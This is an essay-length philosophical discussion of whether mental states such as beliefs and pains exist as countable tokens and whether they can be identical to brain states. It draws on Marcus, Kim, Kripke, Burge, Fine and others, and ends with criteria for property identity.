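Suppose a bull tramples Jones to death halfway across a street. Jones was crossing the street, but he never crossed it. By contrast, if Jones was believing that the end was nigh, then he believed it. Marcus takes this test from Anthony Galton's *The Logic of Aspect*, along with a related claim about time. A state that lasts for an hour holds throughout every minute of that hour, but no part of a street-crossing is itself a crossing of the street. Crossings have a beginning, a middle and an end, and Marcus thinks this is why we can ask how many there were. We ask instead how long someone has held a belief.

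We do sometimes ask how many times something has been in a state. Jell-O, for example, can be liquid, then set, then liquid again. Marcus answers that we are then counting events, namely the times it became liquid or stopped being liquid. In other cases, a word for a state is also a word for an event. If someone asks how many times you have wanted to punch a man in the nose, you count episodes, such as enjoying the thought of it. But you might want to punch him only because somebody is paying you to, and have no such episodes.

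We can ask whether a woman's kidneys are the ones she was born with, and anyone who knows what a kidney is knows what the alternative would be. If Jones has always believed that Nixon was a genius, we might likewise ask whether his belief today is the same token as yesterday's or an exact duplicate that replaced it overnight. Marcus doubts that this question describes two possibilities, because nothing we know about beliefs tells us how they would differ. His complaint is not just that Jones would feel no difference. On this view, a belief persists when Jones goes on exemplifying the same universal, not when a particular thing stays in existence, as a kidney does.

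Objects and events also differ from their absences in a way that states don't. There may be three cupcakes in a box, but it makes no sense to ask how many cupcake-absences there are in it, or how many times Marcus didn't cross Samford Avenue in a certain five minutes. But any question about a table's being red, such as whether it was so in 1998, for how long, or whether it still is, can also be asked about its not being red. Marcus's argument requires only that the same questions make sense, not that there is a negative property of being not-red. The contrast isn't as sharp as he suggests, though, because schools count absences. He could reply that they are counting missed lessons.

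The last contrast is grammatical, and Marcus credits it to Alexander Mourelatos. If Jones crossed Samford Avenue three times, there were three crossings of it by Jones. If Jones hates Smith, there is hatred of Smith by Jones, perhaps much hatred, but there aren't three hatreds, because "hatred" is a mass noun like "water". We could start using "a hating" for an episode of angry thoughts about Smith, but that episode wouldn't be the hatred itself, since Jones may have hated Smith for years while rarely thinking of him.

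This view seems the weakest of the four. Hunter, in *The Nature of Believing*, agrees with Marcus that we can't count believings, but denies that believing is like water, because nobody can do more or less believing that a streetcar stops at Garden Avenue. English speakers also count some conditions that look much like states. A silence, for example, is an absence of noise and holds throughout every part of its duration, yet a dinner party can have two long silences.

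### Principles of identity

Marcus explains all four contrasts with the claim that states have no principles of identity. A principle of identity for rivers determines when a river at one time is the same river as a river at another. Today's Mississippi is the river Mark Twain called by that name because it has run continuously since then through roughly the same places, from roughly the same sources to the same ocean. Marcus distinguishes this from a principle of instantiation, which determines whether something is a river at all. The Mississippi is one because it is a large natural stream that empties into an ocean.

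The universal *cat* determines which things are cats and which changes a cat can survive, whereas *red* determines only which things are red. Whether a red thing survives a change of shape depends on whether it is a table, a planet or a face, not on its being red. Marcus adds principles of individuation, which determine how many things of a type there are, and says that states lack these too. He thinks that every particular belongs to some type that supplies such principles. So if believing that Nixon was a genius supplies none, it has no tokens.

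Someone might object that we can count the instances of this belief around a dinner table. Marcus finds it odd to ask how many there are, but says that if we answer at all, we do so by counting the people who have the belief.

Hunter, who builds on Marcus's argument, adds a comparison with owning. Ingrid owns twenty books. Are there twenty ownings, or one owning of twenty books? Nothing we know about ownership settles this, and Hunter doesn't think we are missing a fact that would. It is easier to go wrong with belief, because the word "belief" can also mean what somebody believes, and we can count that. Jones believes that the 504 streetcar stops at Garden Avenue and that it stops at Fern, so she believes two things. Jones has two lungs, but could there also be two believings by her of the first thing? A second *reason* to believe it wouldn't amount to a second believing.

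These questions sound strange, but that may not show much. It would be just as strange to ask whether Ana has had one birth or five, yet her birth was an event, and so a particular by Marcus's own standards. Perhaps some things are particulars even though each person can have only one of them. The question about duplicates is harder to deal with, because we know roughly what would make a birth the same birth, and Marcus claims that we have no such knowledge about beliefs.

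### Causes, grammar, tropes and facts

Jones's belief that Nixon was a genius upset his mother. Smith may share the belief, but Smith's belief didn't upset her. So it seems that Jones's own token of the belief must have upset her.

Marcus compares this with "Smith's fair complexion led to many painful sunburns". Nobody else's complexion gave Smith sunburn, but his complexion is still a property he shares with other people, not a particular thing like an appendix. He burned because he has that property. Likewise, Jones upset his mother because he has the property of believing that Nixon was a genius. The comparison seems right, but it shows only that our causal talk doesn't force us to accept token states. Someone who already believes in them can read both sentences as being about tokens.

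Galton didn't draw Marcus's conclusion from the grammar. He held that "Jane was swimming" and "Jane had a swim" can report the same "objective situation", one as a state and the other as an event. If so, a physicalist might hope to state, in language neutral between states and events, that everything is physical. Marcus replies that nobody has explained what an objective situation is, whether it has parts in time, or when two of them are the same. Until somebody does, there is no thesis to assess. It also won't help to say that grammar shows that there are states and science will discover their nature. No science studies states as such, and learning that Jones's belief is a duplicate of the one he had last week would explain nothing.

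These are good replies to someone who has no account of states. They don't apply to Kim, who says when two states are the same, or to people who believe in tropes.

Marcus says that tropes just are token states, so his argument already covers them. If a car is white all day, he sees no principled way to decide whether it has one trope of whiteness throughout, a new one at every moment, or two that alternate. He also thinks that tropes wouldn't save token identity, because an instance of white can't be an instance of blue. But red and scarlet are the better model for one instance of two properties, because every scarlet thing is red, whereas nothing can be white and blue all over.

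Facts have clearer identity conditions, but these don't help a token identity theorist, because a different property makes a different fact, just as it makes a different state for Kim. Someone might insist that Ana's having a mental property is identical to her having a physical one, even though the properties differ. Marcus says he doesn't understand this, calls it "a desperate measure" and defers a fuller discussion. Since the Macdonalds hold a very similar view, his case against token identity has a gap here.

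Marcus's view does not make him a dualist, because if there are no token mental states, there are no non-physical ones. On his view, physicalists cannot say that each token mental state is a token physical state, or even that some physical token constitutes it. They can still say that mental types depend on physical types.

### Explaining actions without inner causes

Helen Steward had already reached a similar conclusion by asking why anyone believed in token states. In *The Ontology of Mind* (2000, first published in 1997), she argues that it was a serious mistake to treat states as particulars that resemble events. Marcus reports that she traces this mistake to philosophers' reliance on a "network model" of causation, in which many particular items combine to produce each effect. If Ana takes an umbrella because she believes it is raining, then on this model her belief must be one of these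 items, and therefore a particular, even though it doesn't happen in the way that events do.

周 (2000), in *心靈之形上學*, a master's thesis on the book, lists two confusions that Steward finds in the model: treating token states as particulars, and treating whatever is causally relevant as if it did some causing. A missing handrail, for instance, can be relevant to a fall without doing any causing.

Jennifer Hornsby calls Steward's challenge to token states "devastating". Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, makes a related point about two ways of explaining what someone did:

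- She did it because she wanted revenge.
- Her desire for revenge caused her bodily movement.

Suppose a woman spoils a show to get revenge on the producer. She may have slipped a sleeping tablet into the star's drink, or she may have stayed away. If she stayed away, her spoiling the show was not a movement of her body, so there was no such movement for her desire to cause. But "because she wanted revenge" explains what she did equally well in both cases. Hornsby concludes that such explanations are about the woman and why she acted as she did, rather than describing one item causing another, and that we need not think of her wanting revenge as an item inside her.

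Hornsby (2015), in *Causality and “the mental”*, adds the example of Ann, who flattens some dough because she is making bread. Ann does many things between finding the first ingredient and taking the loaf out of the oven. It is hard to believe that a separate belief and desire trigger each one, as if Ann would otherwise stand idle. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and sub-personal*, gives other cases in which philosophers replace people with items. For example, they write that two beliefs produced a third, when in fact a person reached a conclusion.

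White (2018), in *Mental Causation and the Metaphysics of Action*, goes further and argues that the usual problem of mental causation is a pseudo-problem. Kim holds that psychology can explain behaviour only if mental phenomena are links in causal chains leading to bodily movements. White accepts the weaker claim that what people think and want causally explains what they do, but denies that Kim's claim follows from it.

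If Steward, Hornsby and White are right, a popular reason for believing in token states disappears. It doesn't follow that there are none, or that the worry about mental causation goes away. Marcus argues more directly that there are no token states. Steward's conclusion differs slightly from his, because she doesn't assume that a token has to be a particular.

If facts about Ana's neurons fully explain why her arm moved, we can ask what the fact that she wanted an aspirin adds to the explanation. This question arises whether or not her wanting an aspirin is a particular.

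### Beliefs and pains

Marcus limits his argument to beliefs, desires and other attitudes of that kind. Jones may be solving a maths problem and never solve it, so solving a problem is an event and has tokens. Six pangs of jealousy are six events too. (Marcus argues separately, and for different reasons, against identifying mental events with physical ones.)

It is less clear what he should say about Ana's pains. Being in pain passes two of his tests for a state. If Ana is in pain for an hour, she is in pain throughout every minute of it, and we can ask how long she has *not* been in pain. But "pain" has a plural, and she can have one pain in her tooth and another in her ankle. Hunter treats aches and pains as conscious occurrences that we can count, unlike being happy or believing something. Perhaps "being in pain" refers to a state, and "a pain" refers to an event that Ana undergoes while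 she is in that state. Marcus's argument would then not rule out the five pains that Ana, Ben and Carla had, but they would be token events rather than token states.

Matthew Soteriou argues that some mental states are occurrent because of their role in experience. In *Occurrent States*, Steward (2018) replies that it is hard to see how something occurrent could be a state, and that we can account for experience without this extra category.

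Liebesman treats it as relatively uncontroversial that there are states of being in pain. If Hunter is right, pain is the most favourable example Liebesman could have chosen, and what holds for pain may not hold for belief.

### Ana's belief in January

Suppose Ana believes throughout January, and at no other time, that the library closes at six. Kim allows the time of a state to be a period, so there is a state for the whole month:

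[(Ana, that the library closes at six), believing, 1–31 January]

But Ana also believes this throughout 1–30 January, throughout 5–9 January, and so on. The periods differ, so by Kim's identity condition the states differ. If we consider only periods made up of whole days, there is one that lasts 31 days, there are two that last 30 days, and so on down to 31 that last a single day:

1 + 2 + … + 31 = (31 × 32) / 2 = 496

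With periods made up of whole hours, the total is 277,140. If time is continuous, there are infinitely many.

Crossing a street doesn't have this result, because Jones doesn't cross it in any shorter part of the time he takes. The tuples multiply because a state holds throughout every part of its duration, which was the first of Marcus's contrasts. Some events have the same problem, since half of Sebastian's stroll is also a stroll. Hornsby similarly finds it unclear how, when someone pushes a cart for a while, Kim would relate the exemplification of pushing over the whole period to those at the times within it.

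Kim could say that the longer states include the shorter ones. This is more plausible here than it was for the leisurely stroll, because 5–9 January is a part of January. But the total is still useless as a count of Ana's states. Suppose she forgets the closing time on 11 January and learns it again on the 15th. The first ten days now give 55 periods and the last seventeen give 153, for a total of 208. Most of us would say that the gap gave her two spells of believing instead of one, yet the total has fallen by more than half.

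The obvious remedy is to allow only the longest unbroken period:

[x, P, t] is a token state if and only if x has P throughout t and does not have P throughout any longer period that contains t.

Ana is then in one token state if she believes it all month, and in two if she forgets it for four days. We counted pains the same way at the start, where a pain that lasted without a break from breakfast to bedtime was one pain.

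Marcus would probably say that the rule supports his point. It gives the answer two because Ana acquired the belief twice, and acquiring a belief is an event. He made the same reply about the Jell-O, and he asks why the principles for states should have to come from events, when events have their own.

But the rule doesn't mention events, and it doesn't always give the number of times something entered a state. Suppose a woman with naturally blond hair dyes it black in March and blond again in June, and it stays blond. Her hair has had two blond periods, but it has changed to blond only once and from blond only once. We count pieces of rope in much the same way. Each half of an uncut rope is also a length of rope, but the whole is one rope, and we needn't count cuts to know this.

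Marcus has a better reply, which is that we have only counted periods of time. He says that when a state lasts for a while, it is the time that divides into parts, not the state. So there were two periods in which Ana exemplified one universal, just as there were several people at dinner who exemplified one. For beliefs this is hard to resist. Once we know who believed what, and when, there seems to be nothing left to count. (If Ana can believe one thing in two ways, as she did with Venus, we would have to include the ways.)

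When Ana had a toothache and a sore ankle, she had two pains but only one tuple for being in pain, so we must have been counting something other than tuples. Kim's tuples give the least sensible count for pains, where there is clearly something to count. They give the most sensible count for beliefs, but Marcus can say that we don't need them there.

The rule works better against the question about duplicates. If Ana's state consists only in her believing a certain thing for a certain period, then nothing in it could be replaced by a duplicate while she still believed it. Marcus's question would sound odd because its answer is trivial, not because it has no answer. He could object that this principle of identity comes from a general rule about states and not from what it is to believe something, whereas goats and tennis matches each have their own principle, but it isn't obvious why that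 difference should matter.

The rule also needs Kim's restrictions on properties. Without them, we would have to count an extra state, because there is one longest unbroken period, 11–14 January, in which Ana *doesn't* believe that the library closes at six.

Causation is a bigger problem. Suppose Ana believes throughout January that the library closes at six, and leaves work early on 10 January because she believes this. The only token state that the rule allows continues for another three weeks, so most of the supposed cause comes after its effect. Without the rule, we could choose a state that ends before 10 January, but there are 45 such states even if we count only whole days, and no reason to choose one over the others. Hornsby and Steward can avoid the choice. On their view, Ana left early because she believed that the library closes at six, and no token state has to be the cause.

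Even if the rule gives us token states, they are states of Kim's kind. Ana's January belief is a physical state only if believing that the library closes at six is itself something physical. Someone who only wants to count states can therefore use the rule to answer Marcus, but it doesn't help a philosopher who wants a token that could be physical when its type is not.

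## Whether a pain could have existed without hurting

Suppose there are token states, and that whenever Ana has a certain pain, a certain activity goes on in her cortex. The two might still differ in what could have happened to them. If the pain could not have existed without hurting, but the activity could have, then by the indiscernibility of identicals they are two things. A property is essential to a thing if the thing could not have existed without it, and accidental otherwise. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, draw an argument of this kind from Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge. Put in terms of pains and beliefs, it runs:

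1. Every token pain essentially hurts, and every token belief essentially has its content.
2. No token brain state essentially hurts or essentially has a content.
3. So no token pain or belief is a token brain state.

The argument is about tokens, so one can't answer it by saying that Ana's pain is one sort of physical occurrence and an octopus's pain is another. If the argument works, Ana's pain isn't a brain state of any sort.

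### Pains and Benjamin Franklin

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, uses "A" to name a particular pain and "B" to name the brain state that an identity theorist identifies with it. It seems that B could have existed without the person feeling any pain, and so without A. Many identity theorists readily admitted this. They thought A was B only contingently, just as Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals but might not have invented them.

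Kripke replies that "the inventor of bifocals" is a description, which someone else might have fitted. "A" and "B" are names, and we go on using them for the same things when we talk about what might have happened. With names, there is no such thing as a contingent identity:

- A is necessarily identical to A.
- If A = B, then B has every property that A has.
- So if A = B, then B is necessarily identical to A.

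An identity theorist who identifies a particular pain, A, with a brain state, B, might still say that B could have existed without any pain. The theorist must then say that A could have existed without being a pain, which Kripke finds "self-evidently absurd". Franklin could have existed without being an inventor, but Kripke denies that a sensation could have existed without being a sensation. He thinks that anyone who defines pain by its causal role has to accept that this is possible. If a brain state is a pain because pinpricks cause it and it causes wincing, and it might have had other causes and effects, then it might not have been a mental state at all.

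The identity theorist could instead accept premise 1 and reject premise 2, denying that B could have existed without pain. Double prefers this reply in *The Inconclusiveness of Kripke's Argument Against the Identity Theory*. If A is B, then B essentially hurts, and what Kripke imagines is some other state very much like B. Kripke thinks we can explain away the appearance that molecular motion could occur without heat, because molecular motion can occur without feeling hot. He thinks we can't explain away the appearance that B could occur without pain in the same way, because nothing can be a pain without feeling like one. Double answers that we dismiss people who claim to imagine heat without molecular motion mainly because we are already convinced that heat is molecular motion. We aren't yet convinced that pain is a physical state, so Double recommends staying agnostic.

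This seems right as a point about how little we can learn from imagining things. But Double gives no reason to believe that B essentially hurts, only a reason not to be sure that it doesn't. Kripke was also cautious about tokens. His main target was type identity, and he said that philosophers who accept only token identity are immune to much of his discussion, though he suspected that they would face fairly similar problems.

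### Arthritis in the thigh

For beliefs, we have evidence besides what seems possible. *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979) describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, but who also falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints.

Suppose that the patient's body had been exactly the same from birth until he spoke to the doctor. He has the same brain activity, hears the same words and makes the same movements. The only relevant difference is that other people also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. In that situation "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the patient has no other word for it. Burge concludes that the patient would not have believed that he had arthritis in his thigh. He would have believed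 something else, which he would have expressed in the same words.

An identity theorist identifies the patient's thought that he has arthritis in his thigh with a neural event, b. This event occurs in both situations. If the thought has its content essentially, it occurs only in the first, so it isn't b.

Some philosophers would reply that thoughts also have a "narrow" content, which stays the same as long as the thinker's insides do. Gibbons (1993) argues in *Identity without Supervenience* that this doesn't remove the conflict. On almost any theory, a neural event has its content because of its relations to other things, such as its causes, its effects and the other states of the brain. If the event could have occurred without those relations, it could have had a different content, or none, even if all the relations are inside the head.

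Burge says that the patient has the same pains in both situations, so his story gives us no reason to think that a brain state could have occurred without its pain. Premise 2 therefore has much better support for beliefs than for pains. Premise 1 has better support for pains, because it is very hard to imagine Ana's toothache existing without hurting, whereas our ordinary talk of "the same belief" is nearly always about what people believe and is little evidence about tokens. So the argument doesn't have two strong premises in either case. Gjelsvik (1986), in *The Token-Token Identity-Theory and Recent Theories of Reference*, similarly calls Kripke's metaphysical argument about sensations weak, but thinks that beliefs about particular things probably do give us reason to abandon token identity.

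Dualists may not do any better with beliefs. David asks why token beliefs should have their contents essentially, even if they are states of an immaterial soul stuff. If an immaterial idea represents a cow grazing in a meadow, perhaps that same idea could have represented flies on a wall. David suspects that dualism seems to fit premise 1 only because dualists haven't said what token beliefs are, apart from being beliefs.

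### Could this very pain have been a tickle?

Fred Feldman replied to Kripke in the early 1970s by rejecting premise 1. He distinguished two claims, which differ in what the word "necessarily" (written □) applies to:

- Necessarily, every pain hurts: □∀x(x is a pain → x hurts).
- Every pain is such that, necessarily, it hurts: ∀x(x is a pain → □(x hurts)).

Feldman accepts that, necessarily, every pain hurts. This would be true even if each pain could have existed without hurting, as long as it would not then have been a pain. On his view, a pain is a brain event that hurts only because of the laws of nature, and those laws could have been different. The event that is Ana's pain might then have been a tickle, or no sensation at all. So although the brain event B could have occurred without being a pain, it doesn't follow that B could have occurred without A, Ana's pain.

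Gibbons defends the same reply for thoughts. Burge had relied on the principle that thoughts are the same if and only if the person, time and content are the same. Gibbons accepts the principle but replies that, like Kim's identity condition, it doesn't determine what a thing could have been like. The thing that is in fact this table could have been made purely as a decorative art object, and then it wouldn't have been a table.

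Burge had anticipated the comparison with inner sentences. In a note to his paper, he says that sentences could have had other meanings because we can identify them by their spelling or grammar alone. We can't assume that thoughts are like this if we are arguing about whether they are physical events. This is fair, but besides assuming it, Gibbons argues for token identity on the familiar ground that a desire and a neural event would otherwise compete to cause the same movement. Someone who finds that argument convincing has a reason to give up the claim that thoughts have their contents essentially.

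Buchanan and Grzankowski object that Feldman's distinction doesn't explain why premise 1 seems true. We might confuse the two claims about all pains, but we can also ask about a single one. Could the pain Ana has in her tooth right now have existed without hurting? This question has no "every" to confuse us, and the answer still seems to be no. The objection is a good one, because Feldman has shown only that we can't infer that Ana's pain essentially hurts from the fact that pains necessarily hurt. He hasn't shown that her pain could have existed without hurting.

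His reply therefore commits us to accepting that Ana's toothache might have been a tickle. The corresponding claim about beliefs seems easy to accept, since few of us have any firm opinion about what a token belief could have been like, but the claim about pains is hard to accept. According to Double, Richard Rorty suggested that identity theorists could talk about "Pains" with a capital P, which are essentially stimulations of C-fibres and only happen to feel awful. Rorty admitted that this changes the subject, but added that "one man's changed subject is another's metaphysical discovery".

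### Made of neurons

Richard Boyd's 1980 reply accepts both premises and the conclusion but denies that this is a problem for materialists, because he thinks they never needed token identity. If we squash a clay statue, the clay survives and the statue doesn't, so the statue isn't the clay. But nobody concludes that the statue is non-physical. The clay makes up, or *constitutes*, the statue. Boyd thinks that physical states constitute Ana's pain in much the same way, whereas a dualist thinks that they merely accompany it.

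Pereboom and Kornblith (1991) attribute this sort of materialism to Putnam and Fodor as well as Boyd, and say it quickly became the standard position. Gjelsvik argues that Davidson's proof, which moves from mental causes to token identity, may establish only this sort of materialism. When we say that a statue is a piece of bronze, we mean that a piece of bronze constitutes it. If events can constitute other events, then "Ana's decision is a physical event" might mean only that a physical event constitutes her decision. To rule this out, Davidson needs a view of when events are identical, in addition to his three principles.

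Saying that B constitutes Ana's pain has an advantage over saying that B is her pain. It seems that her pain could have existed even if slightly different neurons had been active. Kripke thinks that a brain state like B could not have existed without its specific configuration of brain cells, so an identity theorist has to say the same of Ana's pain. Boyd can say that other neurons could have constituted the same pain, just as a statue might have been made from a slightly different lump of clay.

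An obvious drawback of this view is that it gives up token identity. Buchanan and Grzankowski also object that Boyd doesn't say what the pain is. If everything is physical and the pain isn't the neural activity, which physical thing is it? They find the answer that it is identical to itself and nothing else unsatisfying. Boyd suggested that token states may be more like universals, because one token could have different instances in different possible worlds. Buchanan and Grzankowski reply that it is hard to see how a universal could hurt.

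Their demand seems too strong in the case of the statue. If being wholly made of clay is enough to make something physical, then "the statue" is a good answer to the question of which physical thing it is. But while we understand quite well how shaping clay produces a statue, we don't understand how neural activity makes up a pain, and saying that it "constitutes" the pain doesn't explain how.

### Thirty-two things in one place

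Buchanan and Grzankowski accept that a pain isn't a brain state, but they identify it with another physical thing that is in the same place and essentially hurts. They first have to argue that such things exist.

They borrow a style of argument from James Van Cleve. Suppose you buy a hook, a line and a pole. In separate bins at the shop, they don't seem to make up any further object, but once you have tied them tightly together there is a fishing rod. While you are tightening the knots, at what point does the rod come into existence? Any answer would be arbitrary, so Van Cleve concludes that the three things made up an object all along. (We could also conclude that they never do, but Buchanan and Grzankowski set this aside because Kripke and Burge believe in brains.)

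Sarah-Jane Leslie's argument does the same for essential properties. Imagine an object with exactly five properties, where having some of them never requires having or lacking any of the others. It has two of these properties essentially and three accidentally. Is there something else in the same place that has three of them essentially and two accidentally? It is hard to find a principled reason for accepting the original object and rejecting the new one, and the same goes for every other way of dividing up the properties. Each property can be either essential or accidental, so there are

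2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32

ways to divide them, and up to 32 things in one place.

Real properties aren't all independent of one another. For example, nothing could be essentially blue but only accidentally coloured. Fairchild (2022), in *Plenitude, Coincidence, and Humility*, takes plenitude to be just the view that there is a coincident object for every consistent pattern of essential and accidental properties. The view shouldn't also include an account of which patterns are consistent.

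One could object that what is essential to a thing depends on its kind, and that there are kinds such as *statue* and *cat* but none for most of the 32 patterns. We would then need to explain why these are the only kinds, without just listing the things we have words for. Feldman can avoid this issue because he doesn't need anything to hurt essentially.

### Jen's belief that Oscar snores

Kit Fine's theory of "qua objects" is one way to say what these extra things are. Given an object and a property that it has, there is a further object, which we get by combining the two. Socrates was a philosopher, so in addition to Socrates there was Socrates qua philosopher. Fine (2022), in *Acts and Embodiment*, calls Socrates the *basis* of this object and being a philosopher its *gloss*. If *a* is the basis and F the gloss, then:

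- *a* qua F exists at a time if and only if *a* exists and has F at that time.
- *a* qua F is located wherever *a* is.
- *a* and F are both parts of *a* qua F.
- *a* qua F is the same object as *b* qua G if and only if *a* = *b* and F = G.

Buchanan and Grzankowski apply this to Jen, who believes that Oscar snores. Let n be the neural state that we might have identified with her belief. Suppose that a physicalist theory tells us that a state represents that Oscar snores just by having some physical property F, perhaps the function of tracking Oscar's snoring. The state n could have lacked F, but n qua F could not have:

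| What might have happened | n | n qua F |
|---|---|---|
| n occurs and has F | exists and represents that Oscar snores | exists and represents that Oscar snores |
| n occurs but lacks F | exists but does not represent this | does not exist |
| n does not occur | does not exist | does not exist |

So n qua F essentially represents that Oscar snores, as premise 1 requires of Jen's belief. n qua F is also in Jen's head, because n is, even though F may involve Oscar, who is outside her head. Other physicalists have tried to answer Burge's argument by identifying beliefs with states of the brain together with its surroundings, which spreads a belief out over space and time.

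For pains, we need a physical property that hurting consists in. Some philosophers think that being in pain is being in a state that represents damage to the body, and we could use whatever physical property representing such damage turns out to be. But Feldman thought that a physical property makes a brain state hurt only because of laws that could have been different. If so, and F is a physical property that makes n hurt, then n qua F has F essentially but could still have existed without hurting.

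We could avoid this problem by using hurting as the gloss. If n hurts, then n qua hurting exists, and it essentially hurts. Buchanan and Grzankowski point out that even most contemporary dualists accept that physical states have mental properties. But these dualists think that hurting is a non-physical property, and by Fine's conditions the gloss is part of the qua object. So they could agree that Ana's pain is n qua hurting and deny that it is wholly physical. The reply works only if hurting is a physical property. Buchanan and Grzankowski say they aren't trying to answer other arguments against physicalism, but they need an answer to those arguments before they can call Ana's pain physical.

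Buchanan and Grzankowski's view also has drawbacks. On it, Ana's pain could not have existed without n, because n is its basis. They say that when we seem to imagine the pain without n, we are imagining a different pain that feels exactly the same. They also need to explain how a pain could survive the loss of a single electron from n. They hope to do this by treating a lasting state as a succession of qua objects, but they leave the details for later.

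Buchanan and Grzankowski deal with causation by comparing pains to chairs. A chair weighs eight pounds, and so do all its particles taken together, but the chair and its particles don't add up to sixteen pounds, because they share one instance of weight. Similarly, Ana's pain shares its firing rate and mass with her brain state, so the two aren't rival causes of her wince. This shows how the pain can have effects, but not how its hurting can. Buchanan and Grzankowski admit that the gloss may have no effects, and leave this open too.

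There are also too many candidates for being Ana's pain. If hurting is one of Leslie's five properties, then 16 of the 32 things essentially hurt. Fine allows some indeterminacy of this sort for acts. "Smith's act of killing" might refer to an act whose gloss is killing someone or to one whose gloss is killing Jones, and the context may not settle which. We could say the same about "Ana's pain", but we would then need to explain why Ana has one toothache when 16 things in the same place essentially hurt.

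### Which accounts of token states leave room for Feldman?

Davidson's account allows that an event could have occurred without fitting a description it actually fits. If Caesar had recovered, Brutus's stabbing of him would still have occurred, but it would not have been a killing. If "pain" fits an event in the same way, the event could have occurred without being a pain. Fine disagrees about killings. He thinks that an act of killing essentially kills someone, so it is distinct from the act of shooting or stabbing. But even if Davidson is right, pains may not be like killings, because whether a stabbing is a killing depends on what happens afterwards, while Ana's toothache seems to hurt regardless. Davidson's account doesn't require Feldman's reply either, since an event without a constitutive property might still have some properties essentially.

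On the Macdonalds' view, premise 2 is false if the physical and mental properties are related like scarlet and red, because an instance of scarlet could not have existed without being an instance of red. The activity in Ana's cortex could not then have existed without hurting, even though an octopus could be in pain without that kind of activity. If the relation is looser, the Macdonalds will need a reply like Feldman's.

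Marcus thinks there are no token beliefs, so there are none that could have had different contents. Ana could have believed something different, but that is a fact about Ana. If pains are events that we can count, he can't so easily dismiss the question of whether a pain could have existed without hurting.

On Kim's account, the answer depends on whether a state has its constitutive property essentially, which his two conditions leave open. Gibbons notes a tempting line of thought: if a state is nothing over and above someone's having a property, how could it have been the having of a different property? He thinks we can resist this. But suppose we accept it. Then [Ana, being in pain, noon] could not have existed without Ana's being in pain, and premise 1 is true of pains straight away. Ana's brain state, [Ana, P, noon], has the physical property P essentially, and there are three possibilities:

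- P is the property of being in pain. Then the brain state essentially hurts, so premise 2 is false, and the pain is the brain state.
- P is a different property, and someone could have P without being in pain. Then premise 2 is true of this state, and the pain isn't the brain state.
- P is a different property, but nobody could have P without being in pain. Then premise 2 is false, but the pain still isn't the brain state, because the constitutive properties differ.

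The question is again whether being in pain is the same property as P. What could have happened to Ana's pain matters only as evidence about that. Qua objects raise the same question, because two qua objects are identical only if their glosses are, and Fine leaves open when two properties are the same.

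## When two properties are one: the proposed criteria

If properties individuate states, we can't settle whether Ana's pain is a brain state without knowing when one property is the same as another. People who reject type identity need to know this too, because even if they accept that her pain is a brain state, they claim that being in pain is a different property from any brain property. Davidson can individuate events without mentioning properties, but he still faces the question when he denies type identity, which is a claim about properties.

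A criterion of property identity completes the sentence "P = Q if and only if …" with a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Gjelsvik asks for one that settles every case, even if we can't always find out what the verdict is. We can try out the main proposals on four pairs:

- having a heart and having kidneys
- being triangular and being trilateral, or three-sided
- the temperature of a gas and the mean kinetic energy of its molecules
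- being in pain and N, some neural property that accompanies pain in humans.

### Quine's challenge

Sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Quine wanted an equally clear criterion for properties and didn't think anyone had one. His slogan was "no entity without identity", meaning that we shouldn't believe in things of a certain kind unless we can say when one is the same as another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999), he dismissed properties as "creatures of darkness". This attitude has gone out of fashion, and Menzel (2023), in *Pure Logic and Higher-order Metaphysics*, says Quine was fighting a losing battle.

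Gjelsvik distinguishes two of Quine's complaints about properties. The first is that they have no clear identity conditions. Quine thought that properties could be identical only if they necessarily had the same instances, and that we have no clear idea what "necessarily" means here. The second is that our best theories can do without properties. We can say that Ana and Ben are both tall without adding that there is something, tallness, that they share.

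A criterion would answer only the first complaint. Elliott Sober tried to answer the second by arguing that evolutionary biology needs properties, because natural selection is selection for properties, not for particular organisms. Gjelsvik thinks Sober has a very strong case, but suggests that a follower of Quine might describe each episode of selection solely in terms of which individuals reproduced. If we could do this for every science, Kim would have no properties to build his states from.

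Quine's slogan may be too strict. Philosophers have no agreed criterion for when a person at one time is the same person as someone at another, but few conclude that people don't exist.

### The same instances

The simplest proposal copies the criterion for sets:

P = Q if and only if ∀x(Px ↔ Qx)

In words, everything that has P has Q, and everything that has Q has P. This criterion uses nothing that Quine would object to, and it correctly counts being a vixen and being a female fox as one property.

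But suppose again that the creatures with hearts are exactly the creatures with kidneys. (Philosophers have long used this example, although insects have a heart of sorts and no kidneys.) This criterion would make having a heart the same property as having kidneys, which can't be right, because hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it. The criterion also makes the number of properties depend on accidents. If one animal with a heart but no kidneys had lived for even a minute, there would have been two properties instead of one.

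In *Classicism*, Bacon and Dorr (2023) give a short argument against the corresponding view of propositions. "Snow is white" and "Snow is either white or not white" are both true, but only the second is necessary, so they don't express the same proposition. We can argue the same way about properties. Necessarily, anything with a heart has a heart, but it isn't necessary that anything with kidneys has a heart. So something is true of having a heart that isn't true of having kidneys, and by the indiscernibility of identicals they are different properties.

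### The same instances in every possible case

The obvious repair is to add necessity:

P = Q if and only if □∀x(Px ↔ Qx)

Another criterion counts properties as one when they must have the same instances in every possible situation. Having a heart and having kidneys are then different properties, because there could have been creatures with hearts but no kidneys. Being square and being both rectangular and equilateral are still one property, as they should be. David Lewis went further and identified a property with the set of all its possible instances, including ones that don't actually exist. This gives properties the clear identity conditions of sets, but it requires us to believe in merely possible things.

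We also need to know which cases are possible. Gjelsvik points out that it might be a law of nature that any creature with a heart has kidneys. If "possible" meant "allowed by the laws of nature", we would be back where we started. So we need a wider sense of "possible", and Quine's complaint was that nobody had made such a sense clear. On Bacon and Dorr's theory, the widest kind of necessity can be defined using identity:

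□p means that p is the same proposition as (p or not p).

With this definition, they can prove that properties with necessarily the same instances are identical. This wouldn't satisfy Quine, because the definition explains necessity in terms of the identity of propositions, and he doubted that propositions had clear identity conditions either.

The standard counterexample is being triangular and being trilateral. Necessarily, a closed figure with straight sides has three angles if and only if it has three sides. One argument that these are two properties is that someone might believe a figure has three sides without believing it has three angles. But someone can also want to visit Hesperus without wanting to visit Phosphorus, though they are the same planet. Bacon and Dorr conclude that what people believe or want is a poor guide to identity.

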